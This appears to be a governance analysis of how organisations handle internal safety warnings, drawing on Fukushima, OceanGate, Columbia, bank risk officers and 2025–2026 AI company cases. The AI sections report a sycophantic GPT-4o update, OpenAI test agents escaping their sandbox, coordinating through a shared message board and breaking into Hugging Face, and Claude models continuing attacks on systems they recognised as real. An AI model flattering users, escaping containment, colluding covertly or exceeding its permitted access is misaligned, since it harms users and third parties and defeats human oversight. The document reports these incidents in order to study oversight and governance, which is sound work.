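- In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the order to pay. It held that the forecasts were not "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

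The two courts answered partly different questions. According to CNIC's *The TEPCO Shareholders' Lawsuit*, the 2019 court considered only whether the forecast was reliable enough to justify shutting down the reactors, and did not rule on cheaper measures. The 2022 court held that the operator of a nuclear plant must guard against a severe accident even if the chance of one is remote. It also found that the civil engineers had not considered whether a tsunami could originate off the Fukushima coast when they drew up the method that the executives preferred.

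Whether a warning justified a precaution depends heavily on what the precaution would have cost, by the same comparison of expected costs that applies to stopping a release. Suppose the harm was the 13 trillion yen and moving the emergency power uphill would have cost 13 billion yen (an invented figure). The move would then have been worthwhile if the disaster it prevented had more than a one in a thousand chance of happening. Shutting the reactors for years would have cost far more, so it would have needed a more reliable forecast.

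This cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the 2022 and 2025 civil rulings dealt with the same claim. The High Court required a more compelling forecast to hold the executives responsible.

The judges also had to consider whether acting on the estimate would have prevented the accident. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry association, this question and the reliability of the forecast were central issues in four lawsuits against the Japanese state. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable.

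TEPCO mismanaged the warning if the 2022 civil court was right about the forecast, but if the High Court was right, the evidence was too weak to require action and the executives' decision to wait was defensible. An acquittal does not show that the engineers did poor work, because a court can find a forecast too uncertain to support a conviction and still think it deserved attention.

The company obtained the estimate and its executives considered it, so little in this record suggests that the safety work was only for show. Deferring action is easier to criticise than doubting the forecast, because the executives could have put cheap protection in place while the experts studied the rest.

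### OceanGate: a reply about authority

OceanGate, an American company, took customers to the wreck of the Titanic, nearly 4,000 metres down, in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush. More than five years earlier David Lochridge, then the company's director of marine operations, had objected to the vessel in a written inspection report. The U.S. Coast Guard later made the report an exhibit in its inquiry.

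Lochridge's main concern was the carbon-fibre hull. OceanGate later replaced the hull he had inspected, so the implosion does not prove his finding was right. But the company never had Titan's hull certified by an outside body, so it had no independent evidence against him.

Lochridge's warning quickly reached the top of the company. At a meeting with him on 19 January 2018, Rush said that "there has to be some confidence in senior management" and that signing off the design was not everybody's job, according to a transcript quoted in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. Rush was talking about who was entitled to judge the hull and did not explain whether it would hold. Lochridge testified that the company fired him after he raised his concerns, The Jerusalem Post reports.

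The next warning came from outside the company, in a letter to OceanGate from the Marine Technology Society, a professional body. The letter, dated 27 March 2018, is among the Coast Guard's exhibits. OceanGate carried on, and its staff did not investigate structural anomalies from later dives, according to PortNews (2025). Titan had no audible alarm to warn of trouble in the hull because Rush opposed installing one.

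The Coast Guard's findings, published in August 2025, include "glaring disparities" between OceanGate's written safety protocols and what it did, according to OGV Energy's *OceanGate Titan submersible*. All three people who had served as director of engineering said that Rush made every engineering decision himself. On paper, a mission director had authority over each Titanic dive, but senior leaders let money troubles and customers' expectations come first, according to the report as quoted by The Washington Times (2025). The investigators also found that the company used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns.

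Nearly all of this evidence suggests that the safety role was cosmetic. OceanGate had the job titles and the manuals, but the people who held those titles could not stop a dive that Rush wanted. Rush died in the accident and could not give his side, and some of the witnesses had lost their jobs at the company, so an investigator should treat their recollections with some care. The transcript is stronger evidence because it dates from before the accident.

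### Judging a decision by how it turned out

All three inquiries began after a disaster, which makes hindsight bias and outcome bias more likely. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even if it was reasonable given what the person knew.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested outcome bias with a series of invented decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, the 20 participants rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and lower when they read that the man had died.

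The participants knew everything the physician knew, and the risk was 8% in both versions. If 100 physicians made the same choice, about 92 would get the better rating and 8 the worse one, only because of luck. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692 people, found the bias again when each person read only one version.

A good outcome can also make a bad decision look better than it was. After the foam loss in October 2002, NASA's managers accepted an argument for flying again that was based partly on foam never having caused serious harm. The next shuttle landed safely, and the argument went unexamined. During Columbia's flight Ham reread it and called it "lousy", but her concern was whether it would hold up for the next launch.

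An investigator can limit both biases by writing down answers to the first two questions using only documents from before the accident. They can also show the warning and the reply to an expert who does not know the outcome, and ask what the expert would have done. This is hard with a famous disaster, but it should be feasible with an AI company's memo about a model that few outsiders have heard of.

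### The false alarms nobody investigates

Inquiries also cover a biased sample of warnings, because nobody sets up a commission to study a warning about harm that never happened. If a company ignored all 14 warnings from the invented assessors described earlier, the 4 correct ones would end in serious harm and perhaps in an inquiry, while the 10 false alarms would go unnoticed. Someone who read only the resulting inquiries would conclude that managers are always foolish to ignore the assessors.

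Columbia shows how hard it can be to count false alarms, even in hindsight. Foam came off the tank on most shuttle flights. Among the 72 flights with clear enough pictures, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found seven, including Columbia's last, on which a large piece had come off the same part of the tank. The six earlier flights returned safely, and NASA had not noticed the missing foam on two of them until the investigators had it review old images. To a manager at the end of 2002, a warning about this foam would have looked like another false alarm.

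But six safe returns are weak evidence that a danger is small. If each such loss of foam had a one-in-seven chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of six safe returns in a row would still be (6/7)⁶, or about 40%. A warning that something *could* destroy the shuttle is not a false alarm just because the shuttle returned safely that time, and an investigator who counts it as one is again judging by the outcome.

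The way people look for past cases can also distort the count. Five of the seven foam losses were on Columbia, so the investigators at first suspected that NASA had missed a problem with that shuttle. They concluded that the pattern probably came from uneven camera coverage. NASA had usable pictures of that part of the tank from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights, but from only 14 of the 30 flights by another shuttle, Discovery.

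Warnings that the organisation heeded are a further gap in the count, since nobody can be sure which of them prevented an accident.

A fairer sample would include every warning from a fixed period, whatever happened afterwards, along with the evidence for each warning and the organisation's reply. A regulator may be able to demand such a list, and a board member can ask for one. A journalist with a single leaked memo usually can't get the list, but can ask the source how many similar memos the team wrote that year and how many the company acted on.

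## Warnings inside AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The Columbia investigators could read NASA's emails and meeting transcripts. Outsiders trying to learn what happened to a warning at an AI company mostly have to rely on what the company publishes and what its employees tell journalists. From these sources they can answer some of the six questions and identify which documents a regulator or a court should ask for.

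### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to bring back the previous version.

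Most of what outsiders know about the decision to launch comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. Before the launch, OpenAI put the update through automated tests, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. Experienced designers of model behaviour also talked to it, and some said it felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, so OpenAI launched it. The company later said this was "the wrong call".

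The testers' warning reached the decision-makers in time. By OpenAI's account, the decision-makers considered it and overrode it for a stated reason. The warning was weak in content, because nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had no launch test that could have measured what the testers had sensed.

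However, the reason for overriding the testers was also weaker than it looked. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The trial judged the model by the same kind of ratings. A model that has been pushed towards pleasing users in training will probably do well in a test of whether users are pleased, so the trial was not independent evidence against the testers. Someone at OpenAI could have worked this out before the launch.

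Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes two OpenAI staff members who gave other explanations for the model's behaviour. A model designer blamed the system message (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). The head of model behaviour said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Both explanations concern how the fault arose and add little about how managers handled the warning.

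The testers also had no way to delay the launch because of their doubts. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI has promised to block launches over problems of personality and honesty, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user numbers look good. This is the right remedy, and OpenAI would prove it is keeping the promise if it held back a later launch because its testers had a bad feeling about it.

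The most likely explanation, held with moderate confidence, is a mixture of poor evaluation and mismanagement. The testers' role is unlikely to have been cosmetic, because the decision-makers discussed their findings, and a company that keeps testers for show has little reason to publish that it overruled them.

The testers' notes from before 24 April could change this verdict. "Felt slightly off" is OpenAI's summary, and the vaguer the warning was, the easier it is to excuse the people who overrode it. If the testers wrote that the model agreed with an angry user's worst ideas, the evaluation was good and management was almost entirely at fault. If their notes also described every earlier GPT-4o update as slightly off, and nothing had gone wrong, the decision to launch would look more reasonable.

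### OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the AI agents in these tests (systems that work on their own for long periods) escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, and two employees had complained about how the company monitored its tests.

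The complaint became public on 29 September 2026 in The New York Times. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that the two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach. The employees were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to the version of the article carried by DT Next, an Indian news site.

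This part of the story is fairly solid because the reporters saw the employees' messages. Other parts rely on unnamed employees, who said that no additional security measures followed, that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that each time the company dismissed them or acted too slowly. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took any security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised a need to move faster. In the quoted remarks, he did not dispute the emails or explain the executives' answer. The Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the messages deserve more weight than the article's overall picture of the company.

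The reported answer, if accurate, addressed the schedule but not whether the monitoring was good enough. OpenAI has since published evidence that it was not good enough. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it had mainly monitored the written reasoning of models its staff used for coding, and had paid less attention to models in research and testing. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for, but it supports the two employees' main point.

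Better monitoring might not have been enough, because staff noticed several things in time. The same technical report gives the dates. The "message board" in the table is a shared software store where agents left each other notes.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's chronology mentions no response |
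| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | After the software store crashed, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | No new finding | OpenAI restarted the hacking tests |
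| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed as agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to passwords and keys that matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of incident response. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days before, and another team had seen it in use in May, but the information had not reached those leaders.

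The decision of 27 June is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. Staff expect agents in a hacking test to hack, so an alert about agents probing a network might have looked like the test working as intended. Anyone who knew that agents had reached the internet in May would have had a much stronger reason to stop, but the chronology does not show whether the on-call staff knew this.

Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to justify. By then, responders knew that the software store had come under hostile control during the tests, and they had spent two days repairing it. But OpenAI had treated the warning as only a software fault. The repairs dealt with weaknesses in the software, and the leaders still had not grasped that the agents were cooperating. The day after the restart, agents reached the internet by another route.

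It is also unclear who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says they made that decision. If they only advised, someone else must have been responsible for the decision, and OpenAI does not name that person. One of the remedies OpenAI lists is to clarify who has the right to pause or end an activity when models misbehave, which suggests that the staff on call in June may not have known either.

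OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". No outsider has checked how staff dealt with those signals. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates whether humans could lose control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety research group, to analyse the incident. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The sighting in May, the decision on 27 June and the repairs of early July fall outside that week, so METR and Redwood could study in detail what the agents did but not why people had let the tests continue.

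We have high confidence that the signals between May and July were mismanaged, because OpenAI's own account is enough to support that conclusion. Mismanagement is also the most likely explanation for what happened to the two emails, but our confidence there is only moderate because the executives' answer is public only in paraphrase.

The full email exchange, with dates and names, could change the second verdict. If the executives explained why they thought the existing monitoring was enough, they made a reasoned decision that turned out badly, but if they wrote only about the release date, they never dealt with the warning. The on-call log for 27 June matters as much for the first verdict, because it would show who made the decision and what they knew about May. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and that review would be more useful to outsiders than the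 technical report.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have told it to preserve its internal documents.

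### Did OpenAI punish the people who warned it?

A mismanaged safety function can become a cosmetic one, so the sixth question, about the warning's author and the next warning, matters here. The New York Times article mentions no punishment of the two employees who sent the emails. But around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three other people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

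The three say that OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property. In an open letter to the board and the company's safety committees, the three warned that their dismissal was frightening colleagues still at the company.

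OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length a statement by OpenAI's research leaders, who wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." They also said they had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not say what it was. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accuses the researchers of passing information to an outside review group and others without following the proper procedure.

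Both accounts could be true. If researchers raise their concerns partly by talking to outside evaluators, the same conversation can be a safety warning and a breach of the rules. A better test is whether OpenAI gave the same treatment to other people who broke the same rules. If someone shared equally sensitive material with a business partner and got only a reprimand, the researchers' version becomes much more credible. Applying this test would require the findings of the internal investigation and a list of comparable cases. Until those are available, nobody outside the company can say with confidence why it fired the researchers.

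Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage staff from raising concerns. A board member could measure this effect by comparing how many concerns staff raised in the three months before and after the dismissals. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI at about the time of the dismissals, criticised its culture around risk, Mediafax reports.

OpenAI's treatment of outsiders who reported security flaws looks more like bad organisation than pretence. DT Next's copy of the Times article describes two cases. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, a report from another group, the Objective-See Foundation, stalled in OpenAI's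 official programme for reporting flaws until one of the group's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Both warnings eventually had an effect, but the second needed personal connections to reach the right engineers.

OpenAI also seems to have heeded at least one later internal warning, since it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. That counts against the idea that its safety staff were there only for show. The idea is still possible but unproven, and the evidence for it is much weaker than in OceanGate's case.

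### Anthropic's unread transcripts

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, its rival Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

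The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic says that neither its staff nor Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments, had known about any of them. The models were told in the test instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

Some of the evidence was in the transcripts in plain English for weeks or months before anyone at Anthropic noticed it. In the four runs that affected one of the organisations, the model wrote at some point in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. In another run, a model reasoned that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation and published the package.

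As far as anyone has shown, nobody at Anthropic had drawn a finding from these transcripts before 23 July. Unread transcripts are evidence but not yet an internal safety assessment, so the first of the six questions has no answer, and managers had no warning to lose or override.

Checking beforehand whether the test machines could reach the internet would have exposed the fault without anyone reading a transcript. Anthropic lists that check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with live monitoring and a more thorough review of transcripts and network logs. Reading more transcripts by hand would probably not have helped much, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. A random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them.

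Anthropic's staff acted quickly once they had a finding. The company stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the search, identified the three incidents by the next day and began notifying the affected organisations three days after that. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had let a test continue on what may have been similar evidence. However, Anthropic's staff were looking at their transcripts two days after a rival's breach had become public, when it was much easier to argue for stopping.

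According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and in August found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The reliability of a company's statement that it has found no more incidents therefore depends on how well it searched.

This case is best classified as a failure to detect, which is closest to poor evaluation. Confidence is high that the monitoring was inadequate, since Anthropic admits it, but only moderate that nobody had raised the alarm, because that rests on the company's word. In July, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. Establishing whether a person had noticed something would also require the messages between Anthropic and Irregular from January to July. If even one email asked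 whether the machines were supposed to be online, this would count as an ignored warning.

A regulator comparing companies should be careful with this distinction. If a company never looks for problems, its staff give fewer warnings for managers to ignore. Counting ignored warnings would therefore make it look better than OpenAI, whose staff at least saw the message board in May.

### Disclosures from the end of 2026

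Two reports from the last months of 2026 describe further warnings, but contain too little for a verdict.

UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays a report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, which relied on five unnamed sources. The sources say employees warned OpenAI's management and board about weak internal security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so staff with access could see technical details of many projects they did not work on. Employees feared that a foreign government could get this information fairly easily.

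OpenAI replied that it stores its most sensitive work separately under strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This answer is more specific than the one it gave The New York Times, but it describes current practice, while the warning was about 2022. The board's minutes from that year would show whether the directors discussed the matter and what they asked management to do.

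In October the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it charged with hiding a recording device in a room where executives met. The charge is still only an allegation, and someone could hide a microphone however a company stores its code, so treating the arrest as proof that the employees had been right would be hindsight bias.

The other report is about warnings whose outcome is not yet known. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees at the two companies no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees who know what releasing these models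 could mean told Axios they feared executives would put profits first.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

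No company has yet released a model against these warnings, although staff who want training to stop may feel that companies ignore the warnings every day. Mills has more than two dozen sources, so the worry is not confined to one or two unhappy people. But because Mills does not name them, outsiders cannot tell how many test the models themselves rather than hearing about the results from colleagues.

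Unlike the investigators of Columbia and Fukushima, a board member or regulator can ask the employees now to write down which model they mean, what they think it could do, how sure they are and what evidence would change their minds. They can also ask the executives for a dated reply. If a company later releases one of these models, the employees' answers will already be on paper, whether the release goes badly or well.

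## Checking whom the safety function reports to

A safety function's reporting line is the chain of superiors who set its tasks, pay, budget and tenure. Outsiders can often find it out without seeing any warnings, so it is sensible to check it first. Suppose that in the invented network company the head of safety reports to the head of products, who wants to launch in three weeks. The head of products decides how many testers the safety team has, reads its memos before anyone above her does, and sets the head of safety's bonus every December. Even if she isn't hostile, a head of safety who needs her to approve two more testers in the autumn will hesitate to block her launch in the summer.

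An organisation chart shows the boxes and lines but leaves out most of what gives a superior power over a subordinate. An outsider should try to establish five things:

| Question | Answer that suggests dependence | Answer that suggests independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the head of safety? | The executive whose products the team assesses | The board, or the chief executive with the board's consent |
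| Who sets the head's pay, and for what? | The same executive, with a bonus for sales or punctual launches | A board committee, with no bonus that a delay would shrink |
| Who can dismiss the head? | The same executive, without giving reasons | The board, or a chief executive who must explain the decision to it |
| Who sets the budget? | The product division, a few months at a time | Someone outside the product division, a year or more ahead |
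| Can the head reach the board alone? | Only with slides that the chief executive has approved | Yes, in regular meetings that the chief executive does not attend |

At an AI company, the budget includes computing time as well as salaries. Testers who have to borrow machines from the team training the next model will run fewer tests in the weeks before a launch, when testing is most needed.

Companies listed on an American stock exchange publish some of this information in their annual reports and in the proxy statements they send to shareholders. The proxy statements give the pay of the best-paid executives and describe the board's committees. At a private company, a board member can ask for the information. A job candidate can ask who wrote the last head of safety's appraisal and why that person left. In some industries, the law sets part of the reporting line. Since the financial crisis,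 for example, American rules have required the chief risk officer of a large bank to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

Internal auditors can give staff another route to the board. Schuett suggests that at an AI developer they could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, but he warns that senior managers can capture auditors too.

### Three kinds of independence at NASA

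The Columbia accident investigators found that NASA's safety staff depended for money on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. The staff also could not carry out detailed analyses of their own, so they had to ask the programme for facts.

NASA distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence when it arranges outside checks on its software, and the same terms fit a safety function. Assessors are technically independent if they did not build what they are assessing and can study it with their own methods and data. They are managerially independent if they choose what to examine and report to someone other than the project's manager, and financially independent if that manager cannot cut their budget.

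A safety function can have one of technical, managerial or financial independence without the others. If the network company's testers report to the board but have to use test results that the product engineers choose, they have managerial independence without technical independence. If they can run any test they like but the head of products can stop paying for the machines, they lack financial independence, and will soon lose technical independence too.

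The Columbia investigators wanted NASA to create a technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and be the only body that could grant a waiver, meaning permission to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Before the Challenger accident, the booster project's own manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had granted such waivers himself. Under the investigators' plan, someone with no launch dates to meet would have had to approve each waiver.

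NASA first carried out the plan by having its chief engineer give named specialists authority over particular technical subjects. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it began routing this authority through the directors and chief engineers of its field centres. Engineers with technical authority work alongside a project but report up a chain of command that reaches the administrator without passing through the project's managers. If they disagree with a project manager, they can take the dispute up that chain.

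The later version is probably less independent than the investigators intended, because the director of a field centre also wants the centre's projects to do well. But it keeps the engineers close to the hardware, whereas a specialist at headquarters may be free to object but know too little about the hardware to recognise the real problems.

### The evidence from banks

Banks provide the best figures on reporting lines, since they publish a lot about their management and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them all at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the assets in the country's banking system at the end of 2007. They scored each company for every year from 1994 to 2009 on an index with six parts:

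- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The mean was 4.7%. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index, a fairly ordinary difference between two banks, had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the next year, depending on the statistical controls. That would reduce a fall of 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

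The gain is modest, and its cause is hard to establish. A bank that is already cautious may both take fewer risks and hire a strong risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time. They also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions after a crisis in 1998, reasoning that other banks' reforms should not directly affect this bank's tail risk. The link between score and tail risk held up in both tests. They concluded that changes in the banks' appetite for risk mattered but could not explain the whole link.

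By 2008, an outsider could learn very little from whether a company had a chief risk officer, because all of the companies had one, up from 40% in 1994. But in 2009, the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, they found that lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with better oversight. Yet in about 69% of their yearly observations, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

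The index leaves out the reporting line. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined it in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They collected data on 372 American banks but could find out whom the risk officer reported to at only 85, mostly large ones. Shares in these 85 banks fell by an average of 26% between July 2007 and December 2008. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, banks whose risk officer reported to the board did 24 to 33 percentage points better, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did 28 to 37 points worse, than banks with neither arrangement.

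If those figures were right, $100 of shares in a bank whose risk officer reported to the board would have kept $24 to $33 more of its value. The true effect is probably much smaller. Only seven of the 85 risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so a couple of lucky or unlucky banks could account for much of the difference. Aebi and colleagues also could not reliably rule out that some other trait of these banks explained both the reporting line and the returns. And share prices measure how investors fared, not whether anybody listened to the risk officer.

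Their other results suggest that counting committees is a poor test. They estimate that banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met at least six or seven times a year, and the average was about four. Giving the risk officer a seat on the executive board made no clear difference to returns. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some calculations did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had been pushing for profit before the crisis. Reporting directly to the board won't help a risk officer much if the directors want to take more risk than the chief executive does.

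By contrast, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that chief risk officers encouraged their banks to use new, complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a bundle of loans. Banks had appointed these officers in response to rules meant to control risk, and the banks' holdings of the new derivatives then rose sharply. The study covered the 157 largest American banks, according to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a blog post by Ncontracts, which sells risk-management services.

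Pernell and her colleagues propose two reasons. The first is that the officers arrived with their own agenda, to get the highest return for a given amount of risk. In a news release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says they "rebranded themselves" and saw a bank's safety margins as money that could be earning returns for shareholders. Derivatives helped them raise risk to the limit the rules allowed. The second reason is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to take a risk afterwards. Once a bank had a risk officer, its other managers may have become less careful.

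The University of Toronto, where Pernell holds a research chair, compared the result to making a pyromaniac the fire warden. That seems too harsh, since the officers were doing the job as they understood it and, by Pernell's account, worked within the limits.

The three studies can all be right. Pernell and colleagues studied what happened after banks appointed a risk officer, while the index that Ellul and Yerramilli used also measured the officer's standing and how closely the board was watching. An officer with little standing and a brief to raise returns might well make a bank more dangerous. Some of the link with derivatives could also be reverse causation. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions the following year, perhaps because they had more risk to manage.

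So anyone who asks how the head of safety is paid also needs to ask what would count as a good year for that person. If a good year means that every model launched on time with its paperwork complete, the head has a strong incentive to help models pass review, even when reporting to the board.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when one client, Archegos Capital Management, collapsed. Archegos, a private firm that invested Bill Hwang's fortune, bet on the prices of a few companies' shares through contracts with several banks, and put up relatively little of its own money as security. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for a committee of the bank's board and published its report that July.

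On paper, the bank had the oversight an outsider would look for. The business that dealt with Archegos had its own risk team, a separate credit risk department checked that team's work, and a committee of senior business and risk managers reviewed the clients who could do the most damage. A chief risk officer on the bank's executive board and a risk committee of directors sat above them.

These people did notice Archegos. It broke its risk limits repeatedly and by large amounts. The committee discussed it in September 2020 and on 8 March 2021, and wanted Archegos to put up more security. The business sent Archegos a proposal, but Archegos kept putting off the discussion. In the two weeks before Archegos collapsed, the bank paid it about $2.4 billion, mostly gains on its bets, which the bank could have tried to keep as security.

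The investigators concluded that the bank had controls and that its systems had detected the danger, but that the people who ran the business and the people who were supposed to check them had failed. No one pressed the problem with the bank's most senior executives until Archegos was already collapsing. Each group could see that another was also dealing with the problem, which made it easier for all of them to wait.

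The one clue in the organisation chart was that the head of the risk team inside the business had come from its sales side. A former salesman knows the clients and can make a good risk manager, but the job required him to be hard on the people he had been trying to please. An outsider who asked only whether the team existed and whom it reported to would have missed this.

By the six questions for diagnosing an ignored warning, this looks like mismanagement. The assessments were sound and reached people who could act, and the bank had set up the committee because it wanted such warnings. There is little sign that the risk function existed for show, though the team inside the business came closer to that than the rest of the function did.

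### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reports how the company described the change and links the change to its plan to go public.

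OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the Indian news site ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". An update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes the same statement and adds that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. TNW also admits it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

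Much of the dispute is over the word "disbanded". Nobody disputes that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biological risk and hacking. OpenAI still has a team if several specialists with a common boss count as one, but it may not if a team needs its own head and staff. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems, and no one appears to have lost a job.

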